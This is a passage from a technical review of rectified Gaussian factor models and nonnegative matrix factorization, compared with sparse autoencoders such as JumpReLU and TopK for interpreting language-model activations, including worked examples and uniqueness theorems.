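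For Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, and a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, d × k is about 131 million. That size is manageable in itself, since a sparse autoencoder's encoder multiplies by a matrix just as large. The encoder computes all 32,000 weights at once, which graphics processors do well. This algorithm updates them one at a time, because each weight depends on the latest values of the others. Graphics processors are bad at such sequential work, although they could handle many tokens in parallel.

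The number of rounds is a bigger obstacle. For their main artificial test, Harva and Kabán ran 2,000 rounds from each of ten random starts, a total of 20,000 passes over the data. That is easy with 1,000 short vectors but unrealistic with a language model's activations. A large-scale version would have to update the atoms after each small batch of tokens, as SAE training does, and make far fewer passes.

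### What the experiments found

Harva and Kabán's first test used three hidden factors with different distributions. They drew 1,000 values of each, mixed them into ten observed coordinates with random nonnegative loadings, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They compared their model with positive factor analysis, which gives the factors a truncated Gaussian prior with m = 0. They scored both by signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), 10 log₁₀(variance of the true factor / variance of the error), so each additional 10 dB means a tenfold reduction in error variance.

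| True factor | Probability of zero | Rectified model | Truncated prior, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Gaussian, m = 0, σ = 1 | 0 | 35.4 dB | 15.2 dB |
| Rectified Gaussian, m = 0, σ = 1 | 50% | 46.0 dB | 44.4 dB |
| Rectified Gaussian, m = 1, σ = 0.2 | almost 0 | 21.5 dB | 6.8 dB |

The truncated prior did worst on the third factor, which is almost never near zero. At 6.8 dB, the error variance is about 21% of the factor's own variance, compared with 0.7% for the rectified model. The truncated prior also did badly on the first factor, even though that factor has exactly the distribution it assumes. Harva and Kabán attribute this to the poor estimate of the third factor. The evidence bound was higher for the rectified model, and for both models it was highest at three factors, the correct number.

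The second row is the most relevant to sparse features, and the two methods are nearly tied on it. Half of that factor's values are exactly zero, yet the method whose prior assigns no probability to exact zeros recovered it almost as well as the rectified model did. The rectified model's advantage in this test came from a factor that isn't sparse. None of the three factors is zero more than half the time, so the test provides little evidence about factors that are zero for 99.9% of tokens.

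The second test measured the benefit of a separate noise level for each coordinate. Harva and Kabán generated 100 datasets with two factors, ten coordinates and 250 data vectors. The noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1 or 1, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The rectified model averaged 36.5 dB, compared with 13.0 dB for NMF.

NMF did worse because its squared error counts every coordinate equally, so one very noisy coordinate can dominate the fit. The usual SAE objective has the same weakness. But the data came from the rectified model itself, with noise that varied widely between coordinates, so a gap this wide is unlikely to be typical. A separate noise level per coordinate is also harder to justify in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status.

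The third test used real data, the spectra of 21 elliptical galaxies at 339 wavelengths. Astronomers had long known that these galaxies contain old stars, and wanted to know whether some also contain a younger population. Each wavelength is a data vector and each galaxy is a coordinate, so a factor's values across the wavelengths form the spectrum of one hidden population of stars, and the loadings describe how much of that population each galaxy contains. A prior that favours values near zero was a poor choice because stars emit some light at most wavelengths.

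With two factors, both models found a similar first spectrum, which matched an old stellar population rich in heavy elements. The rectified model's second spectrum had many features of a young population with few heavy elements. According to Harva and Kabán, the second spectrum from the model with the truncated prior was too noisy and too close to zero to have a clear physical meaning. The description length of the data given the factors was about the same for both models, so the rectified model's higher evidence bound came from a shorter description of the factors.

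Nolan and colleagues give a somewhat different picture of the same application. They also tested principal component analysis (PCA) and ordinary factor analysis, and compared the results with detailed physical models of stars. The rectified model had the highest evidence bound and PCA was clearly the worst, but they found that the spectra recovered by all four methods strikingly resembled the physical ones. The evidence that the rectified model fits better is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is easier to interpret. Astronomers could also check these factors against known physics, but there is no comparable way to check the features of a language model.

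### Earlier and later versions

The idea is older than Harva and Kabán's paper. Hinton and Ghahramani's rectified Gaussian belief net has several layers of rectified units, and the mean of each unit depends on the active units in the layer above. With a single hidden layer, it is a rectified factor model with loadings of either sign.

Hinton and Ghahramani infer the code by Gibbs sampling, which updates one factor at a time by drawing a value from its posterior given the current values of the others. That posterior has the same two pieces as before. They sample r rather than s because s has a point mass at zero, where its density is infinite. Each draw depends on the other factors' current values rather than their averages, so sampling can capture explaining away properly if it runs long enough.

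Their test on images of bars is probably the best early evidence that rectified factors can be interpretable. Each image has 6 × 6 pixels and contains only horizontal or only vertical bars. Each of the six possible bars in the chosen direction appears with probability 0.3, so any given bar is absent from 85% of images. After ten passes over 1,000 noisy images, a network with 24 rectified units in its first hidden layer had one unit for each of the 12 bars. The other 12 units had strongly negative means and stayed inactive.

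Ordinary factor analysis with 24 factors found patterns that covered the whole image, with positive and negative parts. A mixture model with 24 clusters learned some single bars and some frequent combinations, and would have needed 126 to cover every combination. But the true parts in this task were unusually clear-cut, and the noise was simple.

Frey and Hinton used the same kind of task to compare their variational method with Gibbs sampling. The two methods took roughly the same time. The variational method found cleaner bars in noise-free images, while Gibbs sampling did slightly better on noisy pairs of stereo images.

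They also classified handwritten digits by fitting a separate model to each digit. With one hidden layer, the rectified model was about as accurate as ordinary factor analysis but used half as many hidden units on average. *Algorithms for approximate Bayesian inference with applications to astronomical data analysis*, a thesis that includes the galaxy work, notes that variational methods generally take less computation than sampling but much more algebra to derive.

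In *Bayesian non-negative factor analysis for reconstructing transcription factor mediated regulatory networks*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2011) returned to Gibbs sampling for a version of the model that other writers have called infinite. The name is a little misleading, because the number of factors is fixed in advance and only the number of clusters of data vectors has no fixed limit. Each cluster has its own means and variances for the factors, so the factors are no longer independent across the whole dataset. In a language model, computer code and ordinary prose might form two clusters, with different features common in each.

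In Meng and colleagues' model, the factors are the activity levels of proteins that switch genes on or off. Such a protein can be fully suppressed, so they wanted factors that can be exactly zero, which a truncated Gaussian can't represent. The loadings can have either sign, since a protein can raise or lower a gene's activity, and most are zero. This makes the model closer to a dictionary for the residual stream than Harva and Kabán's model is.

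The model also includes a constant offset. The factors have positive averages, so subtracting the average from the data first would shift every factor down by its own average, and inactive factors would no longer be at zero.

Meng and colleagues applied the model to 199 genes in 53 breast cancer samples, with 15 proteins. It confirmed 281 of the 282 protein-gene links in a database and proposed 25 new ones. The confirmed links are weak evidence, because the prior already gave each database link a high probability. Meng and colleagues warn that on a large dataset the sampler may not converge in a reasonable number of steps. Their simulation already used 10,000 steps with only 150 genes and 40 samples.

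Rectified factors are still in use. *Nonnegativity Shapes Predictive Uncertainty* (Li, 2026) predicts river runoff from weather using nonnegative patterns. The strength of each pattern is a rectified Gaussian variable that changes smoothly with the weather. The model uses Poisson noise, a distribution for counts, so fitting it involves the logarithm of each strength. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, Li has to smooth out the point mass at zero during fitting. Gaussian noise avoids this problem.

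The main gap in this record is size:

| Problem | Coordinates | Factors | Data vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, Hinton and Ghahramani | 36 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Stereo images, Ghahramani and Hinton | 64 | 64 | 2,000 |
| Artificial factors, Harva and Kabán | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Galaxies, Harva and Kabán | 21 | 2 | 339 |
| Simulated genes, Meng and colleagues | 150 | 10 | 40 |
| Breast cancer genes, Meng and colleagues | 199 | 15 | 53 |

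Li's runoff vectors have 3,780 entries, nearly as many as a Llama 3.1 8B activation vector, but there are only 172 of them. One round of Harva and Kabán's algorithm would take about 3 million times as many operations per data vector for a 32,000-atom Llama dictionary as for the galaxy problem. That dictionary would have eight times as many factors as coordinates, while none of the problems in the table has more factors than coordinates.

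## When the inferred codes contain exact zeros

A prior with a point mass at zero guarantees exact zeros only in values drawn from the prior, as when generating artificial data. Interpretability researchers instead infer the code from an activation vector, which gives them a posterior distribution for each factor. With a rectified Gaussian prior, that posterior puts some probability on exactly zero. To get a code, researchers still have to reduce each posterior to a single number, and whether that number can be exactly zero depends on how they do it.

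### One factor worked through

Take again the example from Harva and Kabán with u = 1.1, v = 0.17, m = −1.5 and w = 1.2. As before, u is the estimate from the data and v its variance, while m and w are the mean and variance of the prior. The totals for the two pieces of the posterior are

inactive: N(1.1; 0, 0.17) × Φ(1.5/√1.2) = 0.0275 × 0.915 = 0.0252

active: N(1.1; −1.5, 1.37) × Φ(0.777/√0.149) = 0.0289 × 0.978 = 0.0283

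The factor is therefore exactly zero with probability 0.0252/0.0535, or about 47%. When it is nonzero, it follows a Gaussian with mean 0.777 and variance 0.149, truncated at zero, which raises the mean to 0.798. The factor is nonzero with probability 0.529, so its posterior mean is 0.529 × 0.798, or about 0.42.

This mean is never exactly zero, because a nonnegative quantity averages zero only if it is certain to be zero, and the active piece always has some probability, even when the data make that probability very small. If researchers report posterior means, every token gets a positive value for every factor in the dictionary.

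Harva and Kabán consider it sensible to report the means of their approximate posterior. This is a good choice for reconstructing the data, because the mean minimises the expected squared error. But it is ambiguous for interpretation, because the mean combines the probability that a factor is present with its strength when present. A mean of 0.42 could describe a factor that is certainly present with strength 0.42, or one that has a 53% chance of being present with a strength of about 0.80.

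The lack of exact zeros hardly matters when factors are rare and the evidence is clear. Suppose a factor is active on 0.1% of tokens, with m = −3.09 and w = 1, and the estimate u has a standard deviation of 0.05. If u = 0, the posterior mean is about 0.000007, far below the typical active value of 0.28, so any reasonable cutoff would remove it. The choice of rule matters more when the evidence is ambiguous.

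### Rules that give exact zeros

One option is to report the posterior median, which is zero whenever the factor has at least a 50% chance of being zero. Statisticians have long used this property to estimate sparse signals. *Needles and straw in haystacks* (2004) uses a prior that combines a point mass at zero with a heavy-tailed distribution, and applies the posterior median as a thresholding rule. *Empirical Bayes, SURE and Sparse Normal Mean Models* (2017) extends the idea to priors whose nonzero part is not centred at zero, including a shifted Gaussian. In the worked example, the median is zero until u reaches about 1.075, then rises continuously to 0.22 at u = 1.1.

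Another option is to report the highest peak of the posterior of r, the value before rectification. This would not work for the posterior of s, because the point mass makes its density infinite at zero, so the highest peak would always be there.

If m is negative, as it is for any factor that is usually off, the inactive piece peaks at r = m. The active piece peaks at

μ = (wu + vm)/(v + w)

provided this is positive. Apart from a constant that both share, the heights of the two peaks are

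inactive: exp(−u²/(2v))

active: exp(−(u − m)²/(2(v + w)))

For positive u, the active peak is higher when (u − m)/√(v + w) < u/√v. Rearranging gives

u > −m / (√(1 + w/v) − 1)

The code is zero below this threshold. At the threshold, it jumps to −m/√(1 + w/v), and above the threshold, it equals μ. With the example's numbers, the code stays at zero until u reaches 0.816 and then jumps to 0.528. At u = 1.1, it is 0.777.

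The table shows how much the rules can disagree, with the same v, m and w throughout.

| | u = 0.3 | u = 0.9 | u = 1.1 | u = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of zero | 92% | 68% | 47% | 0.2% |
| Posterior mean | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 1.56 |
| Posterior median | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.56 |
| Highest peak of r | 0 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.57 |

At u = 0.9, the highest-peak rule gives 0.60 even though the factor is probably zero. The rule always does this just above the jump. Substituting the threshold into the two totals shows that the factor is zero there with probability κ/(1 + κ), where κ = √(1 + w/v). This probability exceeds one half because κ is greater than 1. It is 74% in the example and 95% for the rare factor described above.

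This happens because a peak's height isn't the same as the probability around it. The inactive piece keeps the wide, low shape of the prior, while the active piece is narrow and tall. The inactive piece's width doesn't affect the activation vector, so that width is a poor reason to call a factor active.

A better rule would give zero if the probability of zero is above one half, and otherwise the mean of the active piece. For the rare factor, this raises the threshold from about 0.16 to 0.21. Researchers could also record the probability that each factor is active and its expected strength if it is. Sampling from the posterior would produce exact zeros too, but the set of active factors would change from draw to draw.

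### Zeros without a point mass

A prior without a point mass can also lead to codes with exact zeros. With a truncated Gaussian prior centred at zero, the posterior of one factor is a Gaussian with mean wu/(v + w), cut off at zero and rescaled. It gives exactly zero no probability. But its highest point is at

max(0, wu/(v + w))

which is exactly zero whenever u is zero or negative. If u = −0.3 and the variances are as before, the most probable value is 0, the probability of exactly 0 is also 0, and the posterior mean is 0.23.

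The zero appears because the density is highest at the edge of the allowed range, which is also how penalised semi-NMF produces zeros. A point mass is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for zeros in the reported code.

A prior that puts positive probability on exactly zero gives the zeros a clearer meaning, because the posterior then includes a probability that the factor is absent. That probability may be more useful than the zero itself to someone who wants to know whether a token has anything to do with legal language.

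### How sparse autoencoders set values to zero

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes Wx + c and then applies a function that sets many of these values, called pre-activations, to zero. Besides the ReLU, two functions are common:

- JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature learns its own threshold.
- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the others to zero.

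Both are in current use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from the search for a sparse code. The search starts from a code of all zeros and takes one step that reduces the squared error. It then replaces each resulting value u with the nonnegative z that minimises ½(z − u)² plus a penalty. A penalty of λz gives max(0, u − λ), a ReLU with an offset. A fixed penalty of λ for any nonzero value gives a JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ). Allowing at most k nonzero values gives TopK. A full search would repeat these steps many times, but an SAE stops after one and learns separate encoder weights to compensate.

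The next table compares these functions with the highest-peak rule. All except TopK have a threshold of 0.816. For TopK, the four columns show four features of the same token.

| | u = 0.3 | u = 0.9 | u = 1.1 | u = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an offset of 0.816 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1.18 |
| Highest peak of r | 0 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

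The highest-peak rule falls between ReLU and JumpReLU because it jumps at the threshold but also shrinks the values above it. When the prior is much wider than the error in u, the shrinkage nearly disappears, and the rectified model is practically a JumpReLU with a threshold of roughly −m√(v/w). For the rare factor, for example, the code jumps to 0.154 when u reaches 0.162, then rises almost one for one with u.

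Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain why a jump is useful. When a feature is absent, its pre-activation is usually low but not always negative, so a plain ReLU produces some false positives. Lowering the offset removes them but also makes the encoder underestimate the feature when it is present. JumpReLU avoids this trade-off by using the threshold only to decide whether the feature is active.

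The threshold θ is awkward to train because a slight change in it usually doesn't alter which features are active, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from pre-activations that fall within a narrow window around θ. A rectified factor model wouldn't need this estimate, because its threshold follows from m, v and w, which the model learns anyway. That threshold also rises automatically when the data are noisier.

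More importantly, the factor model subtracts the contributions of the other factors when calculating u, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU treat each pre-activation separately. TopK compares features, but only by size, so k larger features can exclude a feature even if their directions are unrelated to its own. *BatchTopK: a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* describes a variant that ranks activations across a batch of tokens during training, so the number of active features can vary between tokens. After training, a single threshold for all features can replace the ranking, which makes the encoder a simple kind of JumpReLU.

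The choice of function also limits which features an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that with a ReLU or JumpReLU, the activation vectors that switch on a feature all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If no flat boundary separates a concept from the others, a single feature can't isolate it. TopK allows more flexible boundaries, but its fixed k is a problem when some concepts need more atoms than others. For example, days of the week seem to occupy a two-dimensional subspace in some models, whereas truth may need only one direction.

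In a rectified factor model, the boundary of the region where a factor is active is flat only if the other factors stay fixed. Their values also depend on the activation vector, so the region can have a more complicated shape. That might let the model isolate some concepts that a ReLU encoder can't, but nobody seems to have tested this on real activations.

The activation function's effect on interpretability is less clear. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compared TopK with ReLU by summarising each feature as a set of short text patterns. The patterns for TopK features captured over 1.5 times the share of activations that those for ReLU features did, with only slightly lower precision. This fits the idea that a ReLU leaves many weak, spurious activations.

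Methods that already use a threshold differ little in how interpretable their features are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. JumpReLU reconstructed the activations at least as accurately as TopK at the same sparsity, but randomly chosen features from the two methods were about equally interpretable in human ratings and automated tests. A rectified factor model would also have a threshold, so its zeros alone probably wouldn't make its features much easier to interpret than those of current SAEs.

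### Rectified factor networks

Clevert, Mayr and colleagues (2015), in *Rectified Factor Networks*, dealt with the missing zeros differently. They argued that models with rectified priors, including rectified factor analysis, give no posterior probability to negative values, so their posterior means are positive and not sparse. The worked example confirms this for means. The argument doesn't extend to the posterior median or mode, although Clevert and colleagues list both as possible codes.

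A rectified factor network keeps the ordinary Gaussian prior and constrains the posterior mean to be nonnegative. Despite the similar name, it is not a rectified factor model, because values drawn from its prior are negative half the time. The zeros in its inferred codes come entirely from the constraint.

In ordinary factor analysis, the posterior mean for a data vector x is Mx, with

M = (I + AᵀΨ⁻¹A)⁻¹AᵀΨ⁻¹

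where I is the identity matrix and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. The algorithm starts by subtracting the average from the data and then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate Mx for every data vector.
2. Replace the negative entries with zero.
3. Rescale each factor so that its average squared value over the dataset is 1.
4. Update the atoms A by regressing the data on the codes, and update the noise variances from the remaining error.

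Replacing negative entries with zero is a shortcut that ignores correlations between factors in the posterior. The exact constrained solution would account for them, but a standard solver's running time grows with the fourth power of the total number of code entries. Clevert and colleagues therefore try the shortcut first and use slower methods only if it doesn't improve the objective.

The rescaling gives every factor the same overall size, which keeps rare factors in use. Without it, a model with many factors can reach a higher likelihood by treating a small, rare signal as noise and leaving a factor unused. But with the rescaling, some factors describe noise, and someone has to separate them from the real ones afterwards.

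Apart from the rescaling, the shortcut gives the code ReLU(Mx), which has the same form as an SAE encoder. The atoms and the noise determine M, whereas an SAE learns its encoder matrix freely. Clevert and colleagues also mention that a negative prior mean would produce more zeros. It would lower the values before the ReLU, much like a negative bias in an SAE.

The method was tested on artificial 100 × 100 matrices. Each contained 20 hidden patterns, and each pattern affected some columns in some rows. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, 5 or 10. The results are averages over 900 matrices.

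| Method | Zeros with 50 factors | Zeros with 100 factors | Zeros with 150 factors | Squared error with 150 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified factor network | 75% | 81% | 85% | 17 |
| The same without rescaling | 74% | 79% | 80% | 142 |
| Denoising autoencoder with ReLUs | 66% | 69% | 71% | 130 |
| Factor analysis with a Laplace prior | 4% | 6% | 4% | 46 |
| Ordinary factor analysis | 1% | 1% | 1% | 16 |

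People often use the Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, to encourage sparsity, but at most 6% of the resulting code was near zero. This is good evidence that a sparse prior doesn't guarantee a sparse code. Clevert and colleagues counted only exact zeros for the rectified factor networks, but for the other methods they counted any value with magnitude below 0.01. Many posterior means from a rectified factor model could also count as zeros by that looser standard, but the comparison didn't include such a model.

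The codes were also much less sparse than the data. Given the sizes of the patterns, a typical row contained only about three of them, but a network with 150 factors and 85% zeros uses about 22 factors per row. The low error is not clearly a good sign either, because much of each matrix was noise, which a good model should leave unexplained.

The method found some interpretable factors in real data. Clevert and colleagues applied a network with 500 factors to measurements of gene activity from two drug development projects. One factor picked out a few compounds that strongly reduced the activity of tubulin genes, which cells need for proper division. This suggested that the compounds damage genetic material, and microscope images confirmed the predicted signs of damage. Other unsupervised methods had missed the pattern. This is a selected example, but it shows that a nonnegative code with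 exact zeros can isolate a rare and meaningful cause.

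## When nonnegative factors are parts, and when they are unique

Much of the reputation of nonnegative factors comes from experiments on photographs of faces. In 1999, Lee and Seung applied NMF to such photographs and obtained atoms that looked like eyes, noses and mouths. Principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers, gives blurry whole faces instead. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) also reports recognisable parts from running NMF with 49 atoms on 13,232 photographs. If something similar happened with activation vectors, each atom might stand for one concept instead of a mixture.

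### Why adding without subtracting might give parts

Lee and Seung's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each face is a sum of atoms multiplied by weights.
2. No weight is negative, so the sum never subtracts an atom.
3. No atom has negative entries, so one atom can't remove brightness that another has added.
4. A face can therefore use an atom only if the atom fits inside it. A nose fits inside many faces, but a whole face fits inside few others, so a small set of atoms has to consist of pieces.

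The last step depends on zeros in the data as well as on nonnegativity. "Fitting inside" means that sⱼaᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢ for every pixel i. If a pixel is completely dark (xᵢ = 0), every atom in use must be zero there. But if no pixel is completely dark, a faint whole face fits inside every photograph, and the atoms need not contain any zeros.

In practice, NMF only sometimes gives parts. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, reproduced the original result but got whole faces from a second collection of less carefully aligned photographs. On small patches of natural scenes, NMF produced round blobs instead of the oriented edges that most researchers consider the right basic features.

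Hoyer's remedy was to set the sparseness of the atoms or the codes to a chosen value, on a scale from 0 (all entries equal) to 1 (a single nonzero entry). For the second collection of faces, raising the sparseness of the atoms turned them from whole faces into parts. For the natural scenes, setting the sparseness of the codes to 0.85 produced oriented edges. But for the original faces, sparse codes produced whole faces, because each photograph could use only a few atoms and each atom had to cover more of the photograph.

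This matters for a rectified factor model with rare factors because its codes are sparse but its atoms have no sparsity constraint. In a language model, the equivalent of a whole face would be a single atom for French rental contracts, instead of one atom for French and another for legal language.

A simulation in Townes and Engelhardt's *Nonnegative spatial factorization* (2021) provides better evidence for nonnegativity. They generated 500 measurements across a map, each following one of four spatial patterns. Three models with signed factors returned mixtures of the patterns, while three nonnegative models returned each pattern separately. The set-up favoured the nonnegative models, though, because no measurement combined two patterns. On real gene activity from a mouse hippocampus, the signed models predicted held-out data better.

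### One matrix with two exact answers

Even if one run of NMF finds parts, another run might find different atoms that fit the data equally well. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden treat atoms as the edges of a cone to study when this can happen.

The cone of a set of atoms contains every vector that nonnegative weights can produce from them. Two atoms give a wedge, and three give a triangular pyramid with its tip at the origin and no base. All the data must lie inside the cone. In NMF, the cone must also lie inside the positive orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative. The factorization is unique if only one cone with the chosen number of edges fits between the data and the orthant.

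A small example from Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, has two solutions. Each column of X is a data vector:

```
      0 1 1       1 0 0     0 1 1       0 1 1     1 0 0
X  =  1 0 1   =   0 1 0  ×  1 0 1   =   1 0 1  ×  0 1 0
      1 1 0       0 0 1     1 1 0       1 1 0     0 0 1
```

In the first factorization, the atoms are three simple parts, and each data vector contains two of them. In the second, the atoms are the data vectors themselves, and each is used once. Both have zero error and no negative numbers. If the atoms are scaled to length 1, a sparsity penalty on the weights would be lower for the second, because its weights add up to 1.41 per data vector instead of 2.

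Adding the data vector (3, 1, 1) rules out all but the first factorization. The simple parts can produce this vector with weights 3, 1 and 1, but the other atoms would need weights −0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the weights can't be negative.

A slice through the orthant shows why. It is a triangle whose corners are the three simple parts. The original data vectors lie at the midpoints of its sides, so a smaller, upside-down triangle also contains them, but the new vector lies outside it.

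### Separable and sufficiently scattered data

The strictest common condition for uniqueness is separability, which can apply to either matrix. Codes are separable if every atom occurs alone in at least one data vector. Atoms are separable if each has a coordinate where only it is nonzero.

Donoho and Stodden proved that NMF recovers the true parts if the data are nonnegative sums of separable atoms and include every combination of the parts' positions. They tested NMF on Swimmer, a set of 256 images of a stick figure whose four limbs each take one of four positions. NMF found all 16 limb positions but left traces of the torso in several of them.

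NMF cannot assign the torso uniquely because it appears in every image. Since each image contains exactly four limbs, adding a quarter of the torso to every limb atom reproduces the data exactly. So does adding the whole torso to the atoms for all four positions of the left arm. Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, found that how NMF divided the torso depended on the random starting point. A component shared by all activation vectors would create the same ambiguity, which is a good reason to include a separate constant offset in the model.

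Separable atoms would require each feature to have a neuron that responds to no other feature, which is unlikely in neural networks because so many neurons are polysemantic.

Separable codes require tokens with only one active feature. If features are independent and rare, and an average of L are active per token, the share of such tokens is about L·exp(−L). This is 7% for L = 4 and about one token in 17 trillion for L = 34, the average in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark.

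A weaker condition is that the codes are sufficiently scattered. They don't have to fill the orthant, but their cone must contain the round "ice-cream cone" that just touches each of its faces. For k factors, this cone consists of all nonnegative codes with

s₁ + … + sₖ ≥ √(k − 1) · √(s₁² + … + sₖ²)

A second, more technical requirement is that the codes don't also fit inside a rotated copy of the orthant. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes a result that the factorization is unique if both the codes and the atoms meet these requirements. For the atoms, the requirements apply to the rows of A instead of the columns of S.

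With three factors, the slice through the orthant is again a triangle, and the ice-cream cone's slice is the circle inscribed in it. Codes only need to surround this circle to be sufficiently scattered, whereas separability requires them to include all three corners of the triangle.

Another example from Laurberg and colleagues shows how much easier this is. They mixed three factors two at a time, in proportions of 1 to α, so no factor occurs alone, and gave the atoms the same pattern. The codes surround the circle with a margin if α is below 0.5, that is, if the stronger factor contributes more than two-thirds of the total. The factorization was indeed unique for α = 0.1 and 0.3, but not for 0.5 or 0.7.

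At α = 0.3, the data matrix in this example has no zeros, yet its factorization is unique. Donoho and Stodden argued that strictly positive data always allow several factorizations. Their argument works when there are as many atoms as coordinates, but this example has three atoms and six coordinates.

The codes must contain zeros even if the data don't. The ice-cream cone touches every face of the orthant, and on each face one factor is exactly zero, so every factor must be zero for some data vectors. Rectified Gaussian factors can be exactly zero, while truncated Gaussian factors only come close to zero. This difference may not matter much for large datasets, since Laurberg and colleagues prove that values arbitrarily close to zero can be enough as the data grow.

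These conditions are hard to check when the true codes are unknown, but one strong case can be checked from the data. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) shows that both matrices are separable exactly when k rows and k columns of X form a diagonal pattern, with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a ReLU layer, this would mean finding k neurons and k tokens such that each neuron fires on a different one of these tokens and on none of the others.

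### What changes when atoms can be negative

The residual stream has entries of both signs, so its atoms must too. The cone they generate therefore doesn't have to stay inside the nonnegative orthant, and any cone that contains the data can be widened and still contain it. Donoho and Stodden conclude that nonnegative codes alone never determine the atoms.

Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for legal language. A wider cone has the edges (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). A French text with no legal content has the code (1, 0) in the original cone and (1.33, 0.67) in the wider one:

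1.33 × (1, −0.5) + 0.67 × (−0.5, 1) = (1, 0)

The legal parts, −0.67 and +0.67, cancel even though both weights are positive. This is the subtraction that Lee and Seung's argument rules out. Every other text also has a nonnegative code in the wider cone, so the fit is perfect and the cancellation can't be detected from the signs of the codes.

In this example, a sparsity penalty would favour the original atoms, which generate the tighter cone, and so would a prior with a large point mass at zero. The original code contains a zero, and its weights add up to 1. The new code has no zeros, and its weights add up to 2.24 once the atoms are rescaled to length 1.

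Several formal results also work by selecting a tight cone. If every atom occurs alone in some data vector, the atoms are the edges of the data's cone. *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) notes that fast algorithms can then recover both matrices if the atoms are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

If no atom occurs alone, a volume criterion can help make the factorization unique. It fixes the scale of the codes and chooses the atoms that span the smallest volume. When there is no noise, this is equivalent to choosing the codes that are most spread out. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) gives a uniqueness theorem that requires the codes, but not the atoms, to be sufficiently scattered. Fu and colleagues point out that many results for NMF extend to signed atoms. A good semi-NMF method for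 the residual stream might therefore need a volume term in its objective, which ordinary semi-NMF lacks.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives the first necessary and sufficient condition for a form of semi-NMF to recover the true factors, up to scale and a constant shift. The model is an autoencoder that must rebuild the data perfectly from a nonnegative code while keeping the squared sizes of the code and the weights small. The condition is that the factors' values are spread out widely enough. Roughly, they should fill a box, including the corners where several factors take extreme values together.

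The spread needed depends on the angles between the atoms. If two atoms overlap, the penalty on the weights pushes their representations together, and the autoencoder may mix factors that it would have separated if the atoms were at right angles. Whether a method succeeds therefore depends on the penalty as well as the data.

### What independence adds

Unlike semi-NMF, a rectified factor model also assumes that the factors are independent. As in independent component analysis, this assumption resolves the rotation problem when the factors aren't Gaussian. *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search* (Oja and Plumbley, 2004) describes a simple way to use independence when the factors are nonnegative.

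The method first whitens the data, transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It doesn't subtract the average, because that would destroy the information about sign. If the true factors are also uncorrelated with variance 1, the whitened data differ from them only by a rotation or reflection. The method then looks for a rotation Q that makes all the outputs nonnegative.

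Plumbley proved that this recovers the factors if they are independent and "well-grounded". *Advances in Independent Component Analysis and Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* gives the definition: a nonnegative factor s is well-grounded if

P(s < δ) > 0 for every δ > 0

Well-grounded factors can take values arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the outputs are y = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection that does more than reorder the factors. Q must then have a negative entry in some row i and column j. If factor j is large while all the others are close to zero, output i is negative. Because the factors are independent and well-grounded, this combination sometimes occurs, so any such Q eventually produces a negative output.

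Independent rectified Gaussian factors meet these conditions. Rescaling the atoms gives each factor a variance of 1. The probability that a factor is below δ is at least the probability that it is exactly zero, Φ(−m/σ), which is positive for every m and σ.

The exact zeros aren't essential here, since truncated Gaussian and exponential factors are also well-grounded. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough. With m = 5σ, a factor is zero only about three times in 10 million draws, so even a very large sample might not reveal a wrong rotation.

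Plumbley's theorem assumes no noise, but the rectified factor model includes Gaussian noise, which can make the outputs negative even for the correct rotation. Fortunately, the data contain other evidence about the axes. For independent factors and noise, the third-order statistics of the data are

E[(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])(xₗ − E[xₗ])(xₕ − E[xₕ])] = Σⱼ κⱼ aᵢⱼ aₗⱼ aₕⱼ

where κⱼ = E[(sⱼ − E[sⱼ])³] measures the asymmetry of factor j. Gaussian noise is symmetric and adds nothing to this sum. If the atoms are linearly independent and no κⱼ is zero, these statistics determine the atoms up to order and scale, even if the atoms have negative entries.

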